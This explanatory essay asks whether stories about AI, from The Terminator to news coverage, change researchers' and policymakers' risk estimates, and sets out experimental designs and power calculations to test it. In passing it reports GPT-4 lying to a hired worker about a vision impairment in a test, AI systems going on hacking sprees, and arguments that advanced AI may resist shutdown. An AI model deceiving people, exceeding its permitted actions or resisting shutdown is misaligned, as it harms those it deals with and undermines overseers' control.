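# Whether cultural narratives about AI change the risk estimates of researchers and policymakers

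## What would it mean for a story to change an expert's risk estimate?

Cultural narratives about artificial intelligence (AI) are widely shared stories about what AI is and where it leads. The most familiar ones come from fiction, such as those of HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and Skynet in *The Terminator* (1984). Others come from news coverage, popular books and national traditions. A risk estimate is a stated probability of a bad outcome from AI. When that outcome is human extinction or a catastrophe of similar size, people usually call the estimate P(doom). AI researchers (people who publish or work professionally in machine learning), policymakers and company heads all use the term.

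There is no standard method for estimating existential risk from AI. Other kinds of risk assessment can draw on historical data, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that these estimates rest on theoretical argument, expert judgement and reasoning about scenarios that have never occurred. They therefore vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists guesses from 0% (Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety). In October 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that LeCun's view had not changed. When well-informed people differ this much, something besides measured facts may be influencing their estimates, and stories are an obvious candidate.

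Each side of the debate over AI risk accuses the other of being misled by a story. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, warned Washington in July 2026 against basing policy on "science fiction", as Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reports, and called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense". Other critics name a film, usually *The Terminator*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made the opposite complaint in a speech in October 2025. In Clark (2025), *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, the misleading story is the comforting one, that AI is "just a tool" and that people master their machines. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, except that this time, when the light goes on, the creatures are real.

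Both men have a stake in the matter, though that doesn't show whether either is right about the stories. Huang sells the chips and would lose money if adoption slowed. Clark's company campaigns for Washington to take advanced AI seriously, which critics say could also entrench the leading laboratories.

### Attention, concern, probability and policy

A story can change four things about how an expert views a risk, and one can change without the others. Attention is whether the expert thinks about the risk at all, or brings it up unprompted. Concern, or priority, is how much it worries them and where they rank it among other problems. Stated probability is the risk estimate itself. Policy preference is what they want done, such as a pause, a licensing scheme or nothing.

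In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky remarked that people who had watched the *Terminator* films did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date on which Skynet becomes self-aware in *Terminator 2*. Yet when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, the first thing he heard more than half the time was a mention of *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. The films had captured his listeners' attention without persuading them that the war was coming, or as he put it, "The movie is not believed, but it is available." This is only an anecdote, but it shows why a count of film references cannot stand in for a risk estimate.

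Experts, too, can be concerned about a risk they think is overstated. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so unless many people skipped a question, about a fifth of the respondents or more must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because one can think that the public debate exaggerates a danger and still want engineers to pay attention to it. Quoting only one of the figures would therefore give a lopsided picture. Neither figure shows how probable the respondents thought a catastrophe was, since Field measured agreement on a five-point scale. Only about one in ten of the people he invited replied.

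Policy preferences can also differ between people who have the same risk estimate. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all mentioned probabilities of roughly 10 to 25% in interviews, yet all three were still building as fast as before. A person who shares their estimate but concludes that development must stop disagrees with them only about policy.

Among policymakers, attention is often the only one of the four that leaves evidence. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* notes that a 2016 US government document and a 2021 European Commission document never list societal collapse among the risks of AI, but that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, began using the language of existential risk in September 2023. AlgorithmWatch is an advocacy group hostile to that language, and it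 blames the industry for the shift. The documents show a change in what officials talked about, but none of them contains probabilities.

### How a story could act on a judgement

Yudkowsky's essay on "generalization from fictional evidence" remains the standard account of how a film can distort someone's reasoning even when nobody believes it. The phrase means drawing conclusions about the real world from statements that an author invented and selected for fiction. He had coined it earlier, in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*.

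Part of Yudkowsky's argument concerns the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how readily an example comes to mind. History offers no example of a machine takeover, so people recall a film instead and treat it as if it were a historical case. He parodies this with a listener who objects that building a very smart AI led to nuclear war on Alpha Centauri.

He also put the point in terms of bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds in favour of a claim. Suppose that a scenario as specific as the one in *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in capsules, starts at odds of 1 to 2¹⁰⁰. Ninety-eight bits of evidence would bring the odds to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Six more would bring them to 16 to 1, or about 94%. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to make the scenario worth considering, but a film gets people to consider it without providing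 any. Nobody can count the bits for a real forecast, so these figures are only illustrative. They do suggest looking for an effect in experts' choice of which outcomes to estimate as much as in the estimates themselves.

Yudkowsky also argued that stories supply default assumptions. An author has to choose one future and cannot write "I don't know", so every story comes with its details already fixed. In his example, someone who starts from *The Matrix* pictures robot armies and a long struggle and asks who will win. That person is less likely to ask how many kinds of mind an AI could have, or how far the outcome depends on how people build it. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, as though those were the only choices.

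Yudkowsky admits to reasoning from fiction himself. During one discussion, somebody cited a character from Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* as a sign that linking brains to computers would not raise intelligence much. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then noticed that he was arguing about a fictional character's medical history. This is one self-reported case of a novel briefly influencing a specialist's reasoning, and it did not involve a probability estimate. The essay reports no experiment on films and no estimates taken before and after someone watched one.

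Stories could also lower an expert's risk estimate. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who noted that films hardly ever show humankind going extinct suddenly and without warning, because it wouldn't be much fun to watch. In films the heroes get to fight, and they often win. An expert who had come to expect this might put the danger too low. Friendly robots in fiction could have the same effect, and TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us "good" AI* suggests that they have kept people from seeing what real AI is. This is presumably why the man with the near-100% estimate complains about *The Terminator* almost as much as those who put the risk at zero. Some writers who share his worry still want to use the films as analogies. Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* grants that they treat the problem less well than Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but points out that most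 people will never read the book.

Group membership could also affect an expert's estimate. If a high or low P(doom) marks a person as belonging to one camp, that person has a reason unrelated to evidence to hold it, or at least to state it. Field describes an online debate that has become tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as terms of abuse, and his respondents' answers fell into clusters. People who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off a misbehaving system. People who expected AIs to develop drives for self-preservation tended to be concerned about catastrophe. These clusters look much like the two stories that Huang and Clark complain about.

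Reasoning, as well as loyalty, could produce such a pattern. Anyone who believes that AI is a tool without goals has good reason to trust the off switch, and the correlation would look the same. Field's survey measured correlations among answers given at one time, so it cannot show whether a shared story, a shared argument or a shared set of colleagues explains each cluster.

Finally, a story can influence experts years before anyone asks them for an estimate, by drawing them into a field. Huang himself, whom TechSpot quoted in January 2026, conceded that "many of us grew up and enjoyed science fiction", and some researchers have described its effect on them. Yudkowsky may be an example. Arc, a magazine, recounts that he founded his institute in 2000 hoping to bring on the Singularity, the moment when technological change becomes too rapid to follow, a term Vinge had popularised. Yudkowsky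 later decided that AI would threaten humanity's existence and changed sides, but he was still working on the same question. Arc does not establish that Vinge's writing led him to that question, but if it did, a survey of Yudkowsky's opinions would miss the influence.

### Three hypotheses about experts

Experts may be immune to stories about AI because they know how the systems work. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér 2026), a Hungarian review of research on the social effects of science fiction, finds that many scholars hold a version of this view. They believe that dystopian stories narrow lay people's outlook and turn them against science, while professionals at best draw inspiration from them. Pintér contrasts this view with the work of Jenny Kitzinger, who interviewed scientists and policymakers and studied documents and media coverage. Kitzinger called the assumption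 an alibi because it lets scientists blame films for the public's fears instead of discussing those fears, although nobody has worked out how films affect opinion. She objects to the double standard between lay people and professionals, but her objection leaves open whether scientists are in fact immune.

The opposite view is that experts respond to stories much as the public does. Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, holds that experts and citizens alike turn to fiction when they face a novel problem, because human history contains so few catastrophes caused by new technology. This view has some merit, since researchers are trained in how models learn and where they fail, but not in assigning probabilities to unprecedented events such as human extinction.

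The remaining hypothesis is that stories influence experts earlier, when they choose their field and the questions they think worth asking. A story read at fifteen may determine whether someone becomes a safety researcher or never thinks about the subject, and by the time they are surveyed, another story may not change their estimate. This would be a selection effect, a pattern that arises from who enters a field or answers the survey, without anyone changing their mind. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, attributes AI researchers' long record of bold predictions partly to their worldviews, which would fit this hypothesis. But he also blames vague theory and opportunism, and his critical overview does not test these explanations.

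These hypotheses make different predictions, but the evidence will not always separate them. If researchers who read an alarming story gave the same probabilities as colleagues who read something dull, that would count against the idea that experts respond as the public does. It would not distinguish immunity from early shaping, because both predict no effect. Distinguishing those two requires comparing experts who know the same technical facts but differ in what they read when young or where they grew up, and such comparisons rarely support a firm causal claim. There may also be no single hypothesis that holds for all four outcomes. For example, a story could redirect experts' attention as easily as anyone else's but barely change the probabilities they write down.

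### Where narrative and evidence overlap

A story's effect on a risk estimate is harder to isolate because stories and data often appear together. Clark's speech contains both a bedtime fable and a report that a new Claude model had shown more signs of situational awareness in testing than earlier ones. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes the middle of the three sections in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as a specific science-fiction story of how disaster might happen, placed between the argument and the proposals. The scholarly paper *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) introduces *AI 2027*, a 71-page scenario from April 2025, as a prediction and draws on it alongside theoretical work by Bostrom and I. J. Good.

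Sceptics think this is a category error. Michael Vermeer, who studies emerging technologies at the research organisation RAND, says that forecasts of extinction are better understood as "prophecies", because they all depend on untestable assumptions about how events will unfold. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes him with approval. But his own more reassuring view came from a study in which he and his colleagues considered what AI might do with nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. They were also reasoning about things that have not happened, and it is hard to see how anyone could discuss the subject without doing so.

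Incidents are mixed in the same way, because most people learn about them from news stories. In the autumn of 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told American television audiences that GPT-4, unable to solve a captcha (the distorted letters that websites use to screen out bots), had hired a human worker online and lied to him about having a vision impairment. Nautilus' *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* compares his account with transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test. The model did come up with the lie, but the researchers had told it to hire a human, given it an account on the hiring site, a false name and a credit card, and prompted it when it lost track of the task. Yet Harari's version nearly matches the one in OpenAI's own system card, the document that sets out a model's training and failures, so an AI researcher who read only that primary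 source would have met much the same story.

The coverage of September 2026 repeated the pattern on a larger scale. After several episodes in which AI systems had gone on hacking sprees, the favourite phrase in the press was "gone rogue". The Los Angeles Times' columnist objected that human handlers had encouraged the behaviour and then stopped monitoring it. On NPR's *Cineplexity* (2026), presenter Scott Detrow connected the latest AI news with *The Terminator*, saying "friends, we saw the movie". A policymaker who followed the news that month heard about real events and a familiar kind of fiction at the same time. If her risk estimate then rose, comparing it before and after would not show which had raised it. To find out, a researcher would have to hold the facts fixed and vary only how they were told. A change in answers under those conditions is a framing effect.

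Proof that a story influenced an estimate would not make the estimate wrong. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces today's fears of catastrophe to the disaster films made after 1945, including *On the Beach*, *Fail Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove*. Those three films are about nuclear war, and CSIS itself holds that nuclear weapons could cause an existential catastrophe. A viewer who became more worried about nuclear weapons after seeing one of them would have gained a true belief from fiction. Yudkowsky also allows that what a novelist chose to depict can be modest evidence of what the novelist expected, provided nobody mistakes it for something that happened.

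Arguments about AI also have to be judged on their own merits. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which LeCun co-wrote, refers to a film in its title but argues from biology that survival instincts come from natural selection, which AI systems never went through, so intelligence alone gives them no wish to survive. Safety researchers reply with instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced systems will pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation whatever their final aim, because a system cannot achieve anything once it is switched off. Observing how trained systems respond to attempts to shut them down might help people choose between these arguments, but knowing which films each side grew up watching would not.

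## How could the effect be measured?

The strongest design is randomised exposure, in which researchers randomly assign participants to read or watch either a story about AI or something neutral. People who choose an alarming article may have been worried already, but random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start if the sample is large enough. If their risk estimates then differ by more than chance would explain, the story caused the difference.

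Each participant has two possible answers: Y(1), the one she would give after the story, and Y(0), the one she would give after the neutral text. The story's effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both, because she reads only one text, but researchers can estimate the mean of these individual effects across a group. This mean is the average treatment effect (ATE):

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

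Here E is the mean over everyone in the group. The estimated average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean answer of those who read the story minus the mean answer of those who read the neutral text. If the story readers put the risk at 14% on average and the others at 11%, the estimated ATE is three percentage points.

One ATE can't settle whether stories change the judgements of AI researchers or only those of the public. That depends on the difference between two ATEs:

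Difference = ATE(public) − ATE(experts)

When a story affects experts and the public differently, statisticians call the difference an interaction. Estimating it takes four groups, because some experts and some members of the public must read the story while others in each population do not. If the story raises the public's mean estimate from 30% to 38% and the experts' from 11% to 14%, the increases are eight and three percentage points, so the interaction is five points.

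Experimenters can randomly assign what people read, but not whether they are experts. AI researchers differ from the public in age, education and income as well as in knowledge of AI. Peez, who ran a paired experiment that included 253 US executive staffers, notes that recent research attributes much of the gap between elite and public opinion on foreign policy to such "mundane" differences. A study of AI would therefore need many graduates from other fields in its public sample.

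Even a randomised study can give misleading results. Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which is called a demand effect. If the story contains facts that the neutral text lacks, readers may be responding to those facts rather than to the narrative. If the alarming version irritates some readers so much that they quit halfway through, the people who remain in the two groups are no longer comparable. Experts who have already read many stories about machine takeover may not react to another because they have absorbed the message, and this would make it look as if such stories don't influence them. A five-minute reading is also a poor substitute for years of watching films about AI while growing up.

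### Why two significance tests are not enough

If the story is tested separately on each group, a statistically significant effect in the public and none in the experts does not show that experts resist stories, because the difference between the two effects may not itself be statistically significant. *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006), by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern, explains this problem.

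A significant effect on the public and a non-significant effect on experts does not by itself show that experts are more resistant to a story. Suppose the story raises the public's concern by 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), with a standard error of 0.10 (how far an estimate would typically stray from the truth by chance). The effect is three standard errors from zero, which is clearly significant. Suppose it raises experts' concern by 0.20 standard deviations, but the expert sample is small and the standard error is 0.20. That effect is one standard error from zero, which is not significant. The difference between the two effects is 0.10, with a standard error of √(0.10² + 0.20²), or about 0.22. This difference is less than half a standard error from zero, so the data are compatible with experts responding as strongly as the public, or more strongly.

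Two experiments with equal samples can produce very different p-values by chance. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compared two identical experiments, one with a p-value of 0.2, which nearly everyone would dismiss, and one with a p-value of 0.005, which most would call strong evidence. The estimates lie 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. The difference of 1.53 has a standard error of 1.41, so chance alone would often produce one as large.

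A direct test that finds no significant difference between two groups also doesn't show that they respond alike. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that the effects differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) confirmed the pattern in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, but noticed that few of the treatments had a significant effect on either group: 28 on the public and 30 on the elites. Where the public did respond, the elites' response differed significantly in 43% of cases. That figure is probably too high, because selecting significant results also selects exaggerated ones. Still, a study of AI stories can't show whether experts are harder to influence unless it uses a text that demonstrably influences someone.

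### How many people it takes

Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power in a test at the 5% significance level. For that, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero: 1.96 to reach the threshold for significance, and 0.84 more so that four estimates in five land beyond it. With n people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between their means is √(2/n) standard deviations, so

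smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations.

With 22 people in each group, the smallest effect a study can reliably detect is 2.8 × 0.30, or about 0.85 standard deviations. With 1,000 in each, it is 2.8 × 0.045, or about 0.13. Field had about 22 people in each group because the 87 experts who got past his reading task were divided among four texts. The answers to his five-point questions had standard deviations of 1.03 to 1.32, so an effect of 0.85 would move the average answer by about one point, such as from "neutral" to "agree", which a short text rarely does.

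Researchers can lower the threshold by asking experts the same question before they read the text. Experts' estimates vary widely even before the reading, which hides the text's effect, but researchers can subtract most of this variation if the first answers predict the second ones well. When the correlation between the two answers is r, adjusting for the first multiplies the standard error by √(1 − r²). With r = 0.8, the multiplier is 0.6, which reduces 0.85 to 0.51 and 0.13 to 0.08.

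| People in each group | One effect, asked once | One effect, asked before and after | Experts against public, asked once | Experts against public, asked before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 1.19 | 0.72 |
| 500 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

*Smallest effects detectable with 80% power at 5% significance, in standard deviations, assuming a correlation of 0.8 between the answers before and after.*

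The columns on the right show how much harder the question about experts is. Comparing two effects involves four groups, each with its own sampling error, so the smallest detectable difference is √2 times as large as the smallest detectable single effect. The difference may also be small. Gelman calculates in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) that a study with 80% power to detect an average effect has only 10% power to detect an interaction half that size. The difference is easier to detect if experts are completely immune, because it then equals the whole effect on the public. If they are only resistant, the study needs more people. According to a calculation on the blog Data Colada, when a first experiment with 100 people has found an effect, showing that the effect is 70% smaller in another group takes 800 people.

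Asking twice has a drawback too, because it can shrink the measured effect. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, reported that repeated questions gave much the same results as single ones. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, checked this on 13,163 American adults by randomising the design across six well-known political experiments. In the three that compared separate groups, an earlier question cut the standard error by between 31% and 48%. But over all six, repeated questioning also shrank the measured effects by about 20%. Allowing for that, two groups of 22 could detect a true effect of about 0.63 standard deviations, still well below 0.85.

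The shrinkage could matter more in a comparison with experts. Jordan and colleagues found it concentrated among people who correctly recalled whether their answer had changed, though they caution that this analysis is only suggestive. A researcher who has published her P(doom) will surely remember it, and may feel bound to repeat it. If experts stick to their earlier answers more than the public does, the method will make them appear unaffected.

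Some experimenters show every participant both versions. This would save money with a scarce group such as AI researchers, but the first text may still influence people's answers after they read the second. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that the estimate combining both reading orders equals the true effect plus half the carryover gap, which here is the neutral text's lingering effect minus the alarming text's. Suppose that the alarming text adds six points to people's risk estimates and the alarm persists in full, while the neutral text has no lingering effect. People who read the alarming text first are still six points up when they answer again after the neutral one. The gap is then minus six, and the study reports an effect of three points instead of six. A statistical test for carryover offers little protection. When Liu and Zhang added an artificial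 carryover effect to a real data set, the usual test missed it.

### Choosing a scale for probabilities

Risk estimates raise a difficulty that ratings of concern do not. A rise of six percentage points means one thing to somebody who starts at 50% and another to somebody who starts at 5%. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), put the two on a common footing:

- from 50% to 56%: ln(0.56/0.44) − ln(0.50/0.50) ≈ 0.24
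- from 5% to 11%: ln(0.11/0.89) − ln(0.05/0.95) ≈ 0.85

A rise of six percentage points multiplies a person's odds by about 1.3 if she began at 50%, but more than doubles them if she began at 5%. In the bits of evidence that Yudkowsky used, the first shift is about a third of a bit and the second about one and a quarter. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, recorded a rise of roughly six points from 50% at a talk at Harvard. The same talk would not necessarily move a sceptical researcher from 5% to 11%.

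Whether experts seem less affected than the public can depend on the scale used. If a story moves everybody by 0.24 log-odds, members of the public who start at 50% move to 56%, and experts who start at 5% move to about 6.3%. The public moved more than four times as far in percentage points, which makes the experts look nearly immune, even though both groups moved equally in log-odds. Percentage points are useful for calculating expected harm. Log-odds are better for measuring how far people revised their beliefs, since the same evidence should shift everyone's log-odds by the same amount wherever they started.

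An answer of 0% has no finite log-odds, so researchers have to replace it with a small number. Their choice can affect the result, because 0.5% corresponds to −5.3 and 0.1% to −6.9. They should fix the rule before seeing the data and then check whether another rule changes the result. They should also let people type any figure. A questionnaire whose lowest option is "under 5%", like the Harvard one, would record no change if a researcher went from 0.1% to 4%, although that is a far larger revision in log-odds than either of the two above.

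### When nobody controls the exposure

A before-and-after survey without a comparison group is inexpensive because it needs only a questionnaire at the start and end of an event. It measures how much answers changed among the people who stayed. Attributing that change to the event requires assuming that their answers would not have changed without it. Demand effects are especially likely because attendees know what the speaker wanted them to think. Selection also makes the result hard to generalize, since people who choose to attend an evening event about extinction are not typical of their profession.

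Panel studies follow the same people for months or years. Researchers can compare the change in risk estimates among those who saw a film with the change among those who didn't, so fixed differences between people, such as upbringing or training, don't distort the comparison. But people choose whether to see the film, and someone whose worries were already growing may see it for that reason. Her later estimate would have risen anyway. People also drop out, perhaps most often those who have lost interest in the subject.

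A panel study provides much stronger evidence when participants are randomly assigned to what they read. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, randomly assigned op-eds to members of the public and to a separate sample of elites, then questioned them again later. The op-eds moved attitudes by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the change lasted at least a month. According to the Yale press release *Study shows newspaper op-eds change minds* (2018), the gap between readers and non-readers narrowed by about half in ten days, then hardly narrowed further up to day 30. An experiment that measured attitudes only on the day of reading would therefore overstate the lasting effect. The op-eds argued about policy, so the size of the effect may not carry over to stories about AI.

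Natural experiments use an event that the researchers did not arrange. If a survey is under way when a film opens, the people who answered the day before should resemble those who answered the day after. The comparison measures the combined effect of everything that changed between those days, so if a laboratory releases a striking new model in the same week, the film's effect cannot be separated from the model's. News events are harder to use because the event itself, like the incidents of September 2026, is evidence about AI risk.

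A staggered film release can partly separate the film's effect from that of technical news. If a film opens in one country two months before another, technical news reaches both at the same time, so researchers can remove its effect by subtracting the change in estimates in the second country from the change in the first. The result is still an average over everyone surveyed, most of whom did not see the film. If one expert in five saw it and the average estimate rose by 0.05 standard deviations, the effect on those who saw it would be 0.25, provided that it had no effect on anyone else. Detecting a rise of 0.05 takes more than 6,000 people in each group, and few countries have that many AI researchers.

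### Comparing countries

Comparisons between countries are the weakest design, but the only one that comes close to measuring the influence of a whole national tradition. They can show that risk estimates are associated with national background, but not that films cause the difference, because countries also differ in their industries, their politics and the sort of researcher who stays or emigrates. Researchers need to establish that answers from different countries mean the same thing before they can argue about which of these differences matters.

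Measurement invariance requires that two people with the same underlying view give the same answers on average, whatever group they belong to. It comes in degrees. At a minimum, answers to the same questions should correlate in each country, so that they plausibly measure one attitude. Comparing effects across countries requires that a given increase in concern raise the answers by the same amount everywhere. Comparing averages also requires that people with equal concern give equal answers. Translating "concerned" as a word closer to "afraid" can break this last condition, since everyone reading it will score lower.

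A randomised experiment repeated in several countries can still measure the effect correctly if translation shifts every answer in one country by the same amount. If the translation lowers answers by half a point, it does so both with and without the story, so subtracting one group's average from the other's removes the error. Subtraction does not correct for differences in how much of the scale people use. Where people avoid the ends of the scale, the measured effect shrinks along with every other difference between answers. The same applies to experts and the public within one country if they use the scale differently.

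Anchoring vignettes can detect such differences. Respondents rate themselves and also the imaginary people in a set of short descriptions. One description might be of a researcher who thinks about catastrophic risk once a year and has changed nothing in her work, and another of a researcher who turned down a job because of it. Suppose two respondents both rate their own concern as 3 out of 5. One gives the imaginary researchers 2 and 4, which places her between them. The other gives them 1 and 2, so by her own ratings she is more concerned than the researcher who turned down the job. Ranking each respondent against the vignettes shows that their levels of concern differ, even though both answered 3.

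The method assumes that people judge the imaginary researchers by the standard they apply to themselves, and that the descriptions mean the same in every language. The second assumption may fail if refusing a job is a more serious step in one country than in another. Stated probabilities need less adjustment because 10% means the same in every language, but they still need some, since some people write 50% when they mean that they have no idea.

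### A study that would answer the question

A decisive study would randomly assign experts and members of the public to read one of four texts of equal length. The neutral text would describe an unrelated technology. The plain text would set out test results and a documented incident involving an AI system, without a plot. The alarming text would present the same facts as the beginning of a machine revolt, and the reassuring text would present them as a fault in a tool that its owners then repaired. The difference in risk estimates between readers of the alarming and plain texts would measure the effect of framing. The difference between readers of the plain and neutral texts would measure the effect of technical evidence on the same scale. The facts should be new to the experts, perhaps results that a laboratory agrees to share shortly before publication, because otherwise the plain text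 would give them nothing to respond to.

The main outcome would be each participant's estimate of the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, typed as a number and analysed in log-odds. Before giving this estimate, participants would list the AI risks that come to mind, which measures attention. Afterwards they would rate their concern, rank AI among other global problems, choose between policies, rate two vignettes and estimate the risk of an engineered pandemic. None of the texts mentions pandemics, so if the pandemic estimate also rises, the story has probably changed readers' mood or their wish to please the researchers. A short quiz would check that the three AI texts had conveyed the same facts and that readers had noticed the difference in tone.

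Each arm would need about 500 AI researchers and 1,500 members of the public, for totals of 2,000 and 6,000. Everyone would take a first survey two weeks before the reading, but a randomly chosen fifth would not be asked the probability question. This would show whether experts stick to their earlier answers more than other people do. If earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, the study could detect a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations between the text's effect on experts and its effect on the public. If the experts' estimates did not change, the 95% confidence interval would extend only about 0.08 standard deviations either side of zero. That would justify calling them immune to the text, whereas a null result from 22 people per group would not.

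Recruiting 2,000 researchers is ambitious but possible, since Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey that reached 2,778. At Field's response rate of about one in ten, it would take at least 20,000 invitations. Policymakers are scarcer. A sample of 250 staffers, about as many as Peez recruited, would be large enough to compare only the plain and alarming texts, and the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.21 standard deviations. Repeating the study over several years would enlarge the sample. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) combined seven surveys to get answers from 4,852 foreign policy elites.

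Before the study began, the researchers would schedule the follow-up for 30 days after the reading, when the early fading that Coppock and colleagues observed should be over. If 30% of participants had dropped out by then, the smallest detectable difference would rise to about 0.16 standard deviations. Because participants would be assigned their readings at random, any technical news during the month would reach all four arms alike.

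This study still could not show whether researchers are immune to stories about AI or were shaped by them early on. The first survey could ask researchers which stories about AI they knew before university and whether these had influenced their choice of field, but answers based on memory could show a correlation at most. Stronger evidence would require following students from before they choose a subject, and the first results would take about a decade.

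## How far do stories move the public, and how do its views differ from experts'?

Researchers have tried parts of that design on the public, usually with headlines or short articles instead of films. The largest project tested the common complaint that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic threat, headlines about present problems such as bias, or headlines about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms, which still worried participants more.

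Random assignment supports a causal claim here about concern, but not about risk estimates. The effect may also wear off, as the effect of the op-eds studied by Coppock and colleagues partly did.

Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's announcement of the study that public debate about the two kinds of risk "shouldn't be 'either-or'". Hoes called the catastrophic scenario "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to her phrase but accepts her result, on the grounds that any bias she had would have pushed her towards the opposite finding.

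Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, argue that messages about extinction have not produced the lasting mobilisation campaigners want. They attribute this to people's reluctance to think about death and their tendency to underestimate exponential growth, and they report that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. Their argument is compatible with the headline experiments, because a story can raise concern about extinction without making it a priority.

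### Does the wording matter, or only the content?

Critics of AI coverage often object to anthropomorphic language, which gives machines human characteristics. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such language changes readers' views. They recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and analysed 815 responses. Most participants read seven or eight pages about either large language models or recommendation systems, in one of two versions. Where one version of the text on language models said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Both versions gave the same facts, so that any difference in readers' views could be traced to the wording.

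Hou and colleagues found almost no effect of wording on 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control over AI, confidence in safety testing and expectations about jobs. They used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the Bayes factors favoured no effect for 12 outcomes and were inconclusive for the other, which was whether AI would match human teachers. With about 360 people on each side, the experiment had 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.21 standard deviations in how much people's answers changed. The results are therefore evidence against a large effect, but wording could still have a slight effect, or one that builds up over years.

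A further 97 participants read unedited excerpts from three articles on the catastrophic dangers of AI, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they took a much less favourable view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor 37). Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change. The evidence was inconclusive on whether participants' views changed about losing control of AI, the outcome closest to the plot of *The Terminator*.

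This part of the study is weaker than the comparison of wordings because Hou and colleagues only compared the same people before and after they read the articles. The questions about safety testing and loss of control also differed before and after, so answers could have changed because the questions did. The result on AI's effect on society does not have that problem. The articles contained arguments and facts as well as alarm, and the experiment cannot show which persuaded people.

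Research on autonomous weapons has looked at fiction more directly. Campaigners for a ban call the weapons "killer robots", and journalists illustrate the subject with images from films. Young and Carpenter ran a survey experiment, which they summarised for the political science site Good Authority, to test whether this influences public opinion. People who had watched a greater number of frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Reminding respondents of popular culture before asking for their views strengthened this link among those who knew the genre well. But the "killer robot" label and the campaigners' references to science fiction had no significant effect on opinion.

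Watching the films is only correlated with opposing the weapons, whereas the label was randomly assigned and had no detectable effect. Carpenter had earlier reported a similar null result, with support for a ban campaign staying the same whether the question called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. She concluded that people fear the weapons themselves, not the name.

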